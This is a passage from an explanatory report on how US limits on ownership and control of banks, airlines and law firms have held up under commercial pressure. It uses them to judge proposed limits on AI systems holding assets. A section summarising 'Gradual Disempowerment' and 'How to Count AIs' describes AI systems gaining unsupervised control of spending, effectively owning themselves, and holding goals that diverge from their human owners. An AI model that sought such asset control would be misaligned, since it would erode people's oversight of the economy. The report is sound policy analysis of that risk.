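# Legal Limits on Ownership and Control That Lasted Under Commercial Pressure, and What They Suggest for AI Systems Holding Assets

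## What an ownership restriction is and how to tell whether it held

An ownership restriction is a law or professional rule that bars a class of people or companies from owning or controlling a kind of business, or caps the share they may hold. The class may be foreigners, commercial companies, or anyone without a professional licence. These rules tend to apply to businesses that legislators believe have a public duty as well as a commercial one, such as banks, airlines and law practices.

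Four American ownership restrictions have stayed in force for decades although investors had strong reasons to want them gone. They are the separation of banking from commerce in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the rule against outside owners of law firms (in its present form since 1983), the 25 percent cap on foreign votes in airlines (1938) and the limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters (1934). Staying in force doesn't mean much on its own, because a statute can remain law for most of a century while the people it excludes get nearly everything they wanted by other means.

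### How ownership and control come apart

Ownership is a legal claim to an asset or to shares in a company, including the right to its profits. Control is the power to decide what a company does or how an asset is used, whether or not one owns it. A shop's sole proprietor has both, but that often changes once someone else puts in money.

A foreigner can run a company that complies with a legal limit on foreign ownership. Suppose the law allows foreigners 25 percent of the votes, and a company has 100 shares with one vote each. A local founder holds 80 and a foreign investor holds 20. The investor has also lent the company most of its working capital, and the loan agreement bars the company from hiring a chief executive, buying equipment or entering a new market without the investor's written consent. The investor may also call in the loan if it loses confidence in the manager, so in practice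 it can dismiss him. The founder wins every shareholder vote but has little control over how the company is run.

In December 2005, a new airline called Virgin America applied to the US government for a certificate to fly within the United States. Only US citizens may hold one. A company counts as a citizen if US citizens hold at least 75 percent of its votes, if its president and two-thirds of its directors and managing officers are citizens, and if citizens have "actual control" of it. A Delaware investment company, VAI Partners, held 75 percent of Virgin America. The other 25 percent belonged to people and companies tied to Sir Richard Branson's Virgin Group, the British business that conceived the airline. Votes were not proportional to shares, and one Virgin executive's 100 shares carried 154,543 votes, or 13.6 percent of the total.

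The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) looked beyond these figures. Virgin Group's loan agreements let it veto certain decisions. Branson had chosen the chief executive more than a year before any American investor became involved. The trademark licence restricted what the airline could do commercially, and the aircraft leases were essentially the ones the company had signed while Virgin Group still controlled it. Two rival airlines said Virgin Group had lent about $131.9 million so far, compared with $10 million from VAI. The department tentatively concluded that Virgin Group and Branson controlled the airline and proposed to refuse the certificate.

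### Bans, caps and separations

Ownership restrictions come in three legal forms. A ban prevents the excluded class from owning any share. Nebraska's rule for lawyers, published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, forbids a lawyer to practise in a for-profit professional corporation if a nonlawyer owns "any interest" in it, with a short grace period for the estate of a lawyer who has died. A percentage cap, like the one on foreign votes in airlines, allows outside investment up to a set percentage. A separation of two lines of business lets anyone own either but not both, so a company that makes cars may not also control a bank.

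The forms of restriction fail in different ways. Any holding breaches a ban, so a breach is easy to recognise. A cap encourages deals that stay just under the limit and make up the difference by contract, as the founder's lender did. Disputes over a separation are mostly about definitions, because a company can legally avoid the rule by getting its subsidiary classified as something other than a bank.

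### Counting shares and asking who decides

A regulator can check compliance with either a numerical test, such as whether foreigners hold more than 25 percent of the voting stock, or an actual-control test, which is based on who really makes the decisions, regardless of shareholdings.

Most mature statutes use both a numerical threshold and a broader test of control. Under the bank holding company law (U.S. Code, 2010), a company controls a bank if it has the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting securities, if it controls "in any manner" the election of a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve Board finds after a hearing that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. The citizenship rule for shipping companies (govinfo) first requires citizens to hold title to the majority of the stock and the majority of the votes. It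 then rules out any contract that gives those votes to a foreigner, and any "other means" of foreign control.

The two tests can also be combined. *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a tiered scheme for banks in which an investor's other ties to the bank must shrink as its voting percentage rises, or the Federal Reserve will presume that the investor has control. The investor may try to rebut the presumption, and the Federal Reserve may still find control based on the facts of a particular case.

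The counting half of the test is mostly objective, but someone has to decide whom to count. VAI Partners was a Delaware company, but when the department traced its ownership through each layer, it found funds in the Cayman Islands and partnerships with foreign members. The department's traditional method treats a limited partnership as foreign if it has even one foreign partner. By that method nearly all of VAI's owners were foreign, which made VAI foreign, so Virgin America failed the 75 percent test as well. It passed the count of officers and directors. The department also had a more lenient method, which it had applied to Hawaiian Airlines, but it reserved that method for foreign investors who were passive and scattered.

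The original statute on airline ownership set requirements only for votes, directors and officers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed airlines, added the actual-control test while enforcing those requirements, in a line of cases going back to 1940. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006), Congress put the phrase "actual control" into the statute in 2003 without defining it, and the inquiry considers the "totality of circumstances", including capital structure, management and contracts. The test is flexible enough to catch a lender with a veto, but because a regulator developed it through interpretation, a later regulator can weaken it the same way.

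### Rules about owners and rules about conduct

A legislature worried about what owners might do can regulate their conduct without restricting ownership. The Texas rules for lawyers, in *Law Firms and Associations*, restrict both. Clause (c) prohibits lawyers from letting anyone who recommends, employs or pays them direct their professional judgment. Clause (d) forbids them to practise in a for-profit professional company in which a non-lawyer owns any interest, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to direct that judgment.

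The conduct rule in clause (c) is narrower and fits the harm better, but it is much harder to enforce. Someone must show that a particular payer interfered with a particular piece of advice, usually after the event and from documents that the client is entitled to keep secret. A bar authority can check compliance with the ownership rule by reading a share register, before any harm occurs. However, the ownership rule also excludes investors who would never have interfered, and people who want to abolish the rule will cite them.

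### What commercial pressure looks like

A restriction has not been tested if nobody wants to break it. Commercial pressure exists when people could make money from the rule's removal and act on that prospect, and their actions can be observed. They apply for licences and waivers. They get legislators to introduce repeal bills or regulators to propose looser interpretations. They pay lawyers and intermediaries to build structures that comply, and they pay extra for a business that already has an exemption. That premium is probably the best single measure of the pressure, because it reflects how much money the rule costs those without an exemption.

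All of these undercount a strict rule's effect, because it also prevents deals that nobody proposes. When the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed in 2005 to relax its interpretation of actual control, it argued that foreign investors often want an active role or some protection for their money, and that its refusal to allow either had effectively closed the global capital market to US airlines. The department was defending its own proposal, so it was not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible.

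Businesses were divided in the same proceeding. Delta, United, FedEx and Boeing supported the change, while Continental, Alaska, US Airways and the unions for pilots, flight attendants and mechanics opposed it. Delta supported a looser standard in general but was also arguing that Virgin America was too foreign to be allowed to fly. A firm can dislike a restriction for limiting its own fundraising but value it for hindering a competitor, so counting only the dislike would overstate the pressure for repeal.

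### Four outcomes

Investors who cannot remove a rule usually look for a workaround, a lawful structure that gives the excluded party much of what ownership would give. The foreign-owned delivery company DHL got an American air network without owning an American airline, through contracts that obliged it to use the flights of ASTAR, an American cargo airline. FedEx and UPS argued that DHL controlled ASTAR. An administrative law judge found that ASTAR was a US citizen, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2004-5-10* (2004) let his decision stand.

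Whether a workaround defeats a rule is a matter of degree, and four outcomes cover the range.

- Held: the class that the rule excludes still does not own or control the business, and has found no cheap substitute for doing so.
- Held with exceptions: the rule binds most of those it covers, but the legislature has exempted some category, or the regulator grants waivers, which are permissions to exceed the limit in a particular case.
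- Bypassed: the text still stands but no longer stops most of what its authors wrote it to stop.
- Repealed: the legislature or professional body has removed it.

It is hard to tell a rule that has held with exceptions from one that investors have bypassed. One useful check is what the excluded party had to give up. Virgin America eventually flew under the Virgin name, with Virgin Group keeping a 25 percent stake, but only after changes listed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007). The company offered to remove the vetoes and consent rights from its loan agreements, replace its chief executive, reduce the number of Virgin Group directors and put Virgin Group's shares into a voting trust. The department asked for more, including a looser trademark licence and advance notice of any new Virgin loan. Three years later it reviewed the airline again and found it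 still under American control, as CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010) reported. Virgin Group kept a brand and a minority return but lost most of its formal powers. That evidence suggests the rule constrained Virgin Group, although it is hard to know from outside how much informal influence survived.

A regulator can create a bypass by changing how it applies a statute, without anyone devising a clever ownership structure. The US Department of Transportation's 2005 proposal would have left the airline statute unchanged but let foreign investors from countries with reciprocal rules take part in an airline's commercial decisions, so long as US citizens kept control of its organisational documents, safety, security and commitments to carry troops and cargo for the military. TTD, the transport unions' federation, objected that the choice of markets, aircraft and fares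 defines an airline, and that the proposal split each carrier into a commercial half that foreigners could run and a regulated half that they could not. The department responded in 2006 by requiring that the American majority be able to revoke any authority it delegated. This safeguard depends on the owners being willing to use it, and they might not be if that meant losing their main source of capital. The department withdrew the proposal before finishing the rulemaking (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2007).

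### The trouble with studying survivors

The comparison should include repealed restrictions as well as lasting ones, because a feature shared by the rules that lasted helps explain their survival only if it was less common among those that were repealed. Suppose that each of the four lasting rules had an organised industry that profited from it and defended it. If repealed rules had such an industry just as often, having one does not help explain why the four lasted.

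Even then, there are few cases, and they are not independent, because the same Congress has written the laws for American banks, airlines and broadcasters. Such a comparison can rule out bad explanations more reliably than it can establish a good one.

### Why the question arises for AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems become the more competitive choice in one role after another, even if machines never suddenly seize power. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to AI. The paper adds that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves".

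"Gradual Disempowerment" briefly mentions rules "restricting AI ownership of assets or participation in markets" in a list of ways to prevent excessive AI influence. The list also includes mandatory human oversight, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, and cultural norms that favour human agency. The paper is not optimistic about any of these measures. It argues that they often sacrifice value, and that the more value a measure sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, so companies may delegate authority to AI systems "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that abstain from such delegation may also fall behind those that do not. The paper concludes that limits of this kind "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones until more robust measures are found.

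That is a prediction about how a type of law holds up under commercial pressure. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it from incentives and examine no past restriction in that passage, so it is fair to check the prediction against older cases. The check has to distinguish ownership from control. Some US states have passed AI exclusion statutes, which declare that an AI system is not a legal person and in some versions that it cannot own property. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate to AI systems, which requires no change of owner. A company can hold the bank account while its AI system makes every payment. AI asset authority, which is broader than ownership, is an AI system's power, legal or merely practical, to hold, spend, acquire or dispose of assets without a human deciding each time. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure, among other things, the scale of unsupervised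 AI spending, which is a measure of control.

Others doubt that keeping assets away from AI systems is the right aim. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities with human owners through which AI systems would hold assets. In response to the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment, it argues that the returns from automating labour will go somewhere regardless, that governments can tax an A-corp's assets and redistribute them, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. It also concedes that if the AI's private goals diverged from those of the A-corp's human owner, the owner might take all the assets as dividends and dissolve the A-corp.

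## How Congress kept most commercial companies from owning banks

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 stops most commercial companies in the United States from owning banks. Commercial companies are those outside finance, such as carmakers and grocers. Since 1956 Congress has redefined "bank" three times and closed three large gaps in the law. It left a fourth open, and in January 2026 Ford and General Motors used it to win approval for their own banks.

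### How the act works

The Bank Holding Company Act applies when a company controls a bank. The act defines "company", "control" and "bank", and an owner is not covered if any one of those definitions isn't met.

The Federal Reserve's current text of the *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* defines a bank as any bank whose deposits are insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that repays depositors when a bank fails. The definition also includes uninsured institutions that both take deposits customers can withdraw by cheque and make commercial loans (loans to businesses). Congress excluded some institutions, including savings associations, credit unions, credit card banks and certain industrial loan companies (ILCs), which are state-chartered lenders that take insured deposits.

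"Company" covers corporations, partnerships and many trusts, but not individuals. The owner of a supermarket company could buy a bank with his own money, although the company could not. As Blair points out in *The Mixing of Banking and Commerce*, an article in the FDIC's research journal, one person may hold a controlling interest in both a bank and a commercial firm.

The act's three tests of control (25 percent of the votes, election of most directors, or a "controlling influence") leave the most doubt about smaller investors. Below 5 percent, the law presumes that an investor has no controlling influence. Above that, the Federal Reserve has since April 2020 applied a tiered scheme with boundaries at 5, 10 and 15 percent of the votes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Rule to Clarify Bank Control Determinations* (2020). It also presumes control once an investor holds a third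 of the total equity, so an investor can't avoid the voting limits by buying non-voting shares, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *Federal Reserve finalizes rule updating controlling influence framework* (2020). According to the same briefing, the Federal Reserve judges business dealings by how much they matter to the bank, not to the investor. A contract that is trivial to a giant retailer can therefore count towards a finding of control if a small bank depends on it.

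Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, which the Federal Reserve supervises. It has two years to dispose of businesses the act does not allow, and the Federal Reserve may extend the deadline by up to three years. A supermarket company that bought an ordinary bank would have to sell either its shops or the bank.

A bank holding company may keep some interests outside banking. It can hold up to 5 percent of the voting shares in any company, and it can own the bank's premises and businesses that serve the bank. It can accept shares in settlement when a borrower defaults, but must normally sell them within two years. It may also own businesses that the Federal Reserve had classed as closely related to banking before a 1999 law opened securities and insurance to many bank owners. Other exemptions are so narrow that hardly any company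 could qualify, such as the one for companies that on January 4, 1977 were both bank holding companies and tax-exempt labour, agricultural or horticultural organisations.

### The case for separation and the evidence

According to Johnson and Kaufman's *A bank by any other name* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2007), Congress wanted in 1956 to prevent excessive economic concentration in banking and conflicts of interest, since a bank might favour the customers of a business with the same owner. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, added instability to these concerns when he defended the separation of banking and commerce before the Senate in the 1980s.

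Blair describes the conflicts of interest that could arise when a commercial company owns a bank. The bank could refuse credit to its owner's competitors, lend to its owner's other businesses on easy terms, or make a borrower buy the owner's products to get a loan.

Deposit insurance makes it more dangerous for a bank to lend to its owner on easy terms. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, so the bank can borrow from them cheaply even when its owner is in trouble. It can then give the struggling owner loans that an ordinary lender would have refused or charged more for. If both the bank and its owner fail, the insurance fund takes the loss, and taxpayers may have to cover what the fund cannot.

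Blair's reply relies mostly on competition. A bank that turns away a sound borrower because it competes with the bank's owner loses the profit on that loan, and the borrower goes to another bank. She concedes that this fails if there are few other lenders, or if the bank has learned enough from its owner's business to lend more cheaply than they can. Federal law also deals with some of the conflicts directly. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit how much a bank may lend to its affiliates and on what terms, and the Bank Holding Company Act itself bans banks from tying loans to most other purchases. A bank's owner can avoid the tying ban by booking the loan through an affiliate that is not a bank. Even so, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, concluded in 2003 that illegal tying was not widespread.

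Blair concludes that there is "no hard evidence" that combining banking and commerce does harm, and no evidence that it does good either. Her article was signed research, not an FDIC finding, although the agency had argued for years that commercial firms should be able to own banks with safeguards in place. On the benefits, she reports that researchers have struggled to find economies of scale or scope in banking. Sears and Ford both bought savings institutions in the 1980s, when the law allowed it, and later sold them, which also does little to support the case for benefits.

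The lack of evidence of harm is weaker support for repeal than it may appear, because the rule itself prevented most of the cases that would have supplied the evidence. The 2003 reviews of tying, for example, covered banks whose owners mostly didn't sell goods, such as cars or groceries, that a loan could be tied to. Europe and Japan, where companies and banks mix more freely, offer some comparison. In the American debate, opponents of mixing cited Japan, where informal links between banks and commercial firms had raised concerns about the safety of banks. But those countries also differ from the United States in how they regulate banks and companies generally. If neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof, and Congress has mostly put that burden on the companies that want to own banks.

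### Three gaps that Congress closed

The 1956 act applied only to companies that owned two or more banks. A company with a single bank could own anything else, and by the end of the 1960s many more companies combined a bank with other businesses. Congress extended the act to owners of one bank in 1970.

Congress created the next gap by narrowing the definition of a bank. The original definition covered any institution with a bank's charter. In 1966 Congress limited it to institutions that accepted demand deposits, which customers have a legal right to withdraw at any time (in practice, checking accounts). According to the Senate report, the aim was to control commercial bank credit, and the old wording might cover companies that owned savings banks or industrial banks. In 1970, when it extended the act to companies that owned only one bank, Congress narrowed the definition again, to institutions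 that both accepted demand deposits and made commercial loans.

An institution no longer counted as a bank under the Bank Holding Company Act if it offered checking accounts or lent to businesses but did not do both. In the early 1980s companies began to set up or buy these "nonbank banks". A retailer could own an insured institution that offered checking accounts and consumer loans, so long as it did not lend to businesses. Johnson and Kaufman report that most of the newly chartered nonbank banks belonged to companies that also owned nonfinancial firms. Volcker called the nonbank bank "a device for tearing down the separation of commerce and banking".

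The Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987 closed this gap by defining "bank" to include every FDIC-insured bank, whatever it did, except those on a list of exclusions. Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, but Congress limited how fast those banks could grow. An owner lost this exemption if it bought another bank or if its existing bank began to combine checking accounts with commercial lending.

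The last of the three gaps involved savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialise in mortgages. A separate law covered their holding companies, but it exempted a company that owned only one thrift from its limits on other business. Sears and Ford had entered the industry this way. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 ended the exemption for new owners and again let existing ones stay.

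| Year | What Congress changed | What remained outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Covered companies with two or more banks | Companies with one bank |
| 1966 | Counted only institutions with demand deposits | Savings banks and industrial banks |
| 1970 | Covered companies with one bank, but required a bank to make commercial loans too | Institutions that did only one of the two activities |
| 1987 | Counted all FDIC-insured banks, with listed exclusions | Owners of a single thrift, owners of ILCs |
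| 1999 | Covered new owners of a single thrift | Owners of ILCs |

Each loophole stayed open for more than a decade, and companies used it before Congress closed it. The laws that closed loopholes in 1987 and 1999 also exempted companies that had already used them. This probably made the laws easier to pass, since the firms with the most to lose had no reason to oppose the legislation. The exemptions also give companies good reason to use a loophole quickly while Congress is debating whether to close it.

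### The exemption that stayed open

Industrial loan companies (ILCs) began in the early 1900s as small lenders to working households that larger institutions served poorly. They became eligible for federal deposit insurance in 1982. When Congress widened the definition of a bank in 1987, Senators Alan Cranston of California and Jake Garn of Utah added an exemption for ILCs in the final drafting. Both sat on the Senate Banking Committee, and their states had more ILCs than any others.

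An ILC qualifies only if, on March 5, 1987, its home state required such institutions to have FDIC insurance or was considering a law that would. Because the date is fixed, no new state can join the seven that Johnson and Kaufman count as meeting the test. The ILC must also either refuse demand deposits, have less than $100 million in assets, or have had no change of control since 1987. A commercial company that wants a new bank with $100 million or more in assets must therefore forgo demand deposits.

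Giving up demand deposits restricts an ILC only slightly. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) explains that ILCs may offer other accounts with cheque-writing, including negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts for consumers. A NOW account works much like a checking account for its holder, but it is not legally a demand deposit. Congress was stricter about the owner's access to the payment system. An ILC loses its exemption if it lets an affiliate run an overdraft, even for part of a day, unless the overdraft was accidental and outside the control of both, or was of a kind the act permits.

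ILCs grew quickly once the other routes had closed. Their total assets rose from less than $5 billion in 1987 to more than $150 billion at the end of 2006, and all but $15 billion of the increase came after 1998. Johnson and Kaufman link the timing to the closing of the thrift route, but Utah had also lifted a freeze on new ILC charters in 1997, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from companies that would otherwise have used that route. The largest ILC in Utah had $290 million in assets in 1987, while the largest at the end of 2006 had $67 billion.

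Even after this growth, ILCs held less than 2 percent of the assets of all FDIC-insured institutions. Commercial companies' share was smaller still, since financial firms owned some of the ILCs. The number of ILCs had also fallen, from 105 to 59.

### Wal-Mart's application

Wal-Mart tried to buy an ILC in California in 2002. The state legislature responded by barring commercial companies from buying them, and Wal-Mart withdrew. In 2005 it applied to the FDIC to insure a new ILC in Utah.

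Federal law did not forbid Wal-Mart from owning a bank. If the new bank met the conditions of the 1987 exemption, Wal-Mart would not have become a bank holding company and could have kept its shops. But its competitors and the banking industry objected that it would gain an unfair advantage by owning a bank without the usual oversight.

In July 2006 the FDIC imposed a six-month freeze on applications to open an industrial loan company (ILC) or take control of an existing one. In January 2007 it extended the freeze for another year, but only for commercial applicants. Wal-Mart withdrew its application in March 2007.

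Organised opposition and the FDIC's willingness to delay stopped Wal-Mart, the country's largest retailer, from using a gap in the statute to own a bank. Delay worked because an ILC cannot use the exemption without deposit insurance, which only the FDIC can grant. The FDIC approved no new ILC between 2008 and 2020, although several companies applied and gave up.

This protection lasted only as long as the FDIC was reluctant to approve ILCs. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, the agency approved ILCs for Square, a payments company, and Nelnet, which started as a student loan servicer and, the FDIC noted, had diversified into education technology and payment processing. The Biden administration approved one, for Thrivent, in 2024. It was reluctant to approve carmakers and proposed a stricter rule for ILC applications, but never finished the rule.

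### Ford, General Motors and the applicants after them

The FDIC approved deposit insurance for Ford Credit Bank and GM Financial Bank on January 22, 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC approves deposit insurance applications for Ford, GM industrial banks*, 2026). Both banks will be based in Salt Lake City and will mostly buy car loans from independent dealers. Ford had applied in 2022. General Motors first applied in 2020, withdrew, and applied again in February 2025, according to the trade news site Banking Dive.

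Carmakers could already lend to their customers through finance subsidiaries that are not banks, but they lacked deposits. Inside INdiana Business' *Automakers want to start banks, hoping to benefit from lighter-touch rules* explains that deposits are a cheaper and steadier source of money than the bond market. In practice, the separation let commercial companies lend but kept them away from insured deposits, where the risk to the public is greatest.

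The FDIC's main condition was a tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 15 percent. This is the ratio of a bank's core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, to its total assets. Ford must put in $1.5 billion at the start, enough to support $10 billion in assets, and General Motors must put in $667 million, enough to support about $4.4 billion. Goodwin describes the ratio as relatively high. It means that a carmaker would have to lose a large amount of its own money before losses reached the insurance fund.

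FDIC rules add limits for parents that the Federal Reserve does not supervise. The parent must let the FDIC examine it and its other subsidiaries, must support the bank's capital and liquidity, and may fill only a minority of the seats on the bank's board. The bank needs the FDIC's permission before it signs any important service contract with its parent or hires a senior executive who has worked for an affiliate in the past three years. Ford can own all of its bank, but the FDIC has limited how Ford can control it.

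The rules do not limit what else the parent may do. Goodwin notes that the conditions the FDIC imposed on applicants in 2008 did, but were otherwise similar. The 1956 act bars commercial owners, while the FDIC now accepts them and tries to protect the bank from them. The FDIC's approach may be a reasonable way to handle conflicts of interest, but it does not address concentrated economic power, which was half of the original case for the act.

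More approvals followed. Edward Jones, a financial firm, received one in February, the FDIC (2026) announced. In May the agency approved a bank for the carmaker Stellantis, also with a 15 percent ratio, according to its press release (FDIC, 2026). OneMain, a consumer lender, reported approval on November 17 on the same terms, according to PYMNTS's *OneMain Financial Gets FDIC Approval to Launch a Bank* (2026). Others have applied. PYMNTS's *Klarna Seeks Green Light to Become a US-Chartered Bank* (2026) reports that they include Klarna, the Swedish "buy now, pay later" company.

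Many of these applicants are financial firms, which raise a different issue from carmakers. A consumer lender that owns an ILC avoids becoming a bank holding company, and so avoids supervision by the Federal Reserve, but it does not mix banking with commerce. Among the companies approved in 2026, only Ford, General Motors and Stellantis clearly cross the line between banking and commerce that Congress drew in 1956.

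### The bill to close the exemption

A week after the Ford and General Motors approvals, Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill to end the exemption for new entrants. The U.S. Senate's *Close the Shadow Banking Loophole Act* (2026) would keep the exemption only for ILCs whose insurance the FDIC had approved by September 23, 2021. The FDIC could still approve applications pending since that date, but only after a public hearing, by a two-thirds vote of its board and before September 30, 2026. The bill would also stop commercial companies from buying most existing ILCs, with a narrow exception for some purchases of shares in listed parent companies.

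The summary in *Kennedy, Kim reintroduce bill to close "shadow banking" loophole* (2026), from Senator John Kennedy's office, says that existing ILCs could continue under current rules. But under the bill's text, Ford's and General Motors' banks would apparently lose the exemption, because Ford's application and General Motors' successful one both came after the 2021 cutoff. The companies would then face the same choice as any other bank owner under the act. If Congress passed the bill in this form, it would depart from its 1987 and 1999 changes, which protected existing owners.

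That would also give two large manufacturers a reason to fight it. By June 2026 the Senate had not acted on the bill since sending it to committee the day it was introduced, according to *Close the Shadow Banking Loophole Act* (2026) on the bill tracker Congress Docket. The deadline for old applications has since passed, so the sponsors would have to amend at least that part.

Support for the bill is unusually broad. *Support for the Close the Shadow Banking Loophole Act* (2026), a joint letter from the Bank Policy Institute and others, represents banks, credit unions and consumer groups, which often oppose one another on other matters. The banks' safety argument may be right, but they also have a commercial interest in keeping competitors out, which helps explain why they have made the argument for so long.

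### Whether the separation has held

Community bankers see the ILC exemption as one more defect to repair in a basically sound law. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2026) calls it a loophole that lets commercial companies own "full-service banks" without full oversight, and wants Congress to close it.

A more pessimistic reading is that the barrier has already fallen, or never really existed. Blair cites a 2003 review by Haubrich and Santos, which found that banking and commerce had always had extensive links, often through arrangements much like those the law prohibited. Manufacturers run finance companies, individuals own both banks and businesses, and banks may take temporary stakes in commercial firms. After 2026, the list also includes three large carmakers.

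Companies can also work around the ownership limits by contracting with a bank for its services. Upgrade, an online lender, has provided more than $53 billion in credit to over 8.5 million customers without owning a bank. According to The Paypers' *Upgrade applies to establish industrial bank*, two partner banks issue its loans and provide its banking services.

Partnering with a bank is not a perfect substitute for owning one. Upgrade has applied for an industrial loan company (ILC) to gain a more direct source of funding. Klarna, which also relies on partner banks in the United States, wants to bring that business in-house. Ford waited more than three years for its approval and accepted a demanding capital requirement. Companies would not go to this trouble if partnerships and finance subsidiaries gave them everything a bank could.

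Some critics oppose the whole policy of separating banking from commerce. Baradaran argues in *Reconsidering the Separation of Banking and Commerce* that the act is outdated and inflexible, and was a major cause of two harmful trends in American banking: banks merged into conglomerates and came to hold similar assets. A speech published by the OCC (2017) argued that dogma about the separation "props up bureaucracies" and prevents any discussion of whether it is still useful. The National Association of Industrial Bankers makes a more practical case, having welcomed the Ford and General Motors approvals as a way to bring regulated banking services to millions more consumers.

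Baradaran questions whether the separation is wise, and she could be right even if it has held perfectly. She also assumes that it has had a large effect. A rule that commercial companies could easily avoid would have done little to shape the structure of American banking.

The evidence so far suggests that the separation has held, with exceptions. The best measure of how far commercial companies have entered banking through ILCs is the share of less than 2 percent at the end of 2006, which is old and leaves out partnerships and finance companies. The number of ILCs has fallen since then, at least in Utah, where most of their assets were. Utah had 33 in the middle of 2006, and Stellantis Bank will join fifteen others, according to the Utah Department of Financial Institutions' *Utah's Commissioner of Financial Institutions Conditionally Approves The Industrial Bank Charter* (2026). This count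 does not suggest that commercial companies have taken over much of the industry, though it doesn't measure the size of the banks.

The exception could grow quickly because its size now depends mainly on the FDIC. Congress did not limit the number of ILCs or their combined assets, and a company that wins approval can keep all its other businesses. So far, the commercial companies approved in 2026 have been carmakers whose banks will mainly finance cars. Approval of a general retailer or large technology company whose bank would be open to all its customers would be much stronger evidence that companies had bypassed the act.

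## How courts and bar associations kept outside investors from owning law firms

In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm. State supreme courts impose this restriction through their rules of professional conduct, most of which follow Rule 5.4 of the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Rule 5.4 permits no outside ownership and has hardly any exemptions, whereas the bank law exempts several kinds of institution. Arizona abolished its version in 2021. Most other states still have the rule, but private equity firms, which buy businesses with pooled money to sell them later at a profit, have begun to invest in the business side of law firms.

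### What Rule 5.4 forbids

Clause (a) forbids lawyers to share legal fees with anyone who is not a lawyer. A lawyer who promises an investor 10 percent of every client's payment violates this clause, even if the investor owns no shares and never gives instructions. Missouri's version of the rule, *Professional Independence of a Lawyer* (Missouri Supreme Court, 1985), allows exceptions, such as payments to a deceased lawyer's estate.

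Model Rule 5.4(b) bars lawyers from forming a partnership with nonlawyers if any of the partnership's work is the practice of law, according to Quimbee's summary, *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4*. A lawyer and an accountant could open a bookkeeping business together, but the business could not offer legal advice.

Clause (c), the conduct rule, stops anyone who pays or recommends a lawyer from directing the lawyer's judgment. Clause (d) does for companies what clause (b) does for partnerships. It bars nonlawyers from owning any share of a for-profit law firm and from having the right to control its lawyers' judgment, so it combines a numerical test with an actual-control test.

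The official comment published by the D.C. Bar describes the limits on fee-sharing as protecting the lawyer's "professional independence of judgment". For example, a quick settlement may be best for the client even though the firm would earn more from a trial. Lawyers are already tempted to favor the trial in such cases, and supporters of the ban fear that an owner with no professional duty to the client would make the temptation worse.

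### Why repeal is difficult

The ABA adopted Rule 5.4 in 1983, but its model rules have no legal force until a state adopts them. Most US jurisdictions follow the rule's bans on fee-sharing and outside ownership, according to APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who specialise in professional ethics. Courts, not legislatures, generally make these rules. Missouri's version is part of its supreme court's rules, and New York's appellate judges adopted theirs in 2009. An investor who wants to own law firms across the country must therefore persuade dozens of courts, one at a time. The judges are lawyers, and they take advice from bar associations and from committees made up mostly of lawyers.

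Repeal in New York would take two decisions, because both the rules of professional conduct and state statutes block outside investment. Repeal in one state also does little for a firm that works in several, because a lawyer who practises in more than one place must follow the strictest set of rules. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, made this point in a footnote to *Jacoby & Meyers v. The Presiding Justices* (2017), its decision on New York's ban.

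Rule 5.4 applies to lawyers, who can lose their licences for breaking it. Investors usually risk only money, but they cannot do a deal without a lawyer. The threat of losing a licence probably deters more deals than a fine on investors would.

Lawyers inside the ABA have tried several times to relax the rule. The Kutak Commission, which drafted the model rules, proposed allowing nonlawyer partners and passive investors, according to Groth's article on firms that mix professions, but the ABA adopted the ban instead. Groth describes two later ABA commissions, one on multidisciplinary practice around 2000 and Ethics 20/20 about a decade later, as "missed opportunities for liberalization". In 2016, an ABA commission on the future of legal services concluded only that the subject needed more study. The ABA reaffirmed Rule 5.4 in 2022, according to *Private Equity Is Coming for Law Firms—and the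 Rules Aren’t Ready*, a post by the law professor Lev Breydo on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### Two challenges in court

Jacoby & Meyers, a New York firm founded in 1972 to serve people of modest means, tried to get the ban struck down. It said it had "numerous offers" from investors and wanted the money for staff, technology and offices. Without outside investors, it had to rely on its partners' savings, its own profits and bank loans, which came with high interest and "intrusive covenants". The complaint about covenants suggests that lenders already had some influence over law firms, which the ban did nothing to stop.

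The firm sued in 2011. Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case because the firm had challenged only Rule 5.4 and not the New York statutes that had the same effect. Courthouse News reports that he also compared law firms on the stock market to a "deal with the devil". The firm appealed, added the statutes and lost again in 2015.

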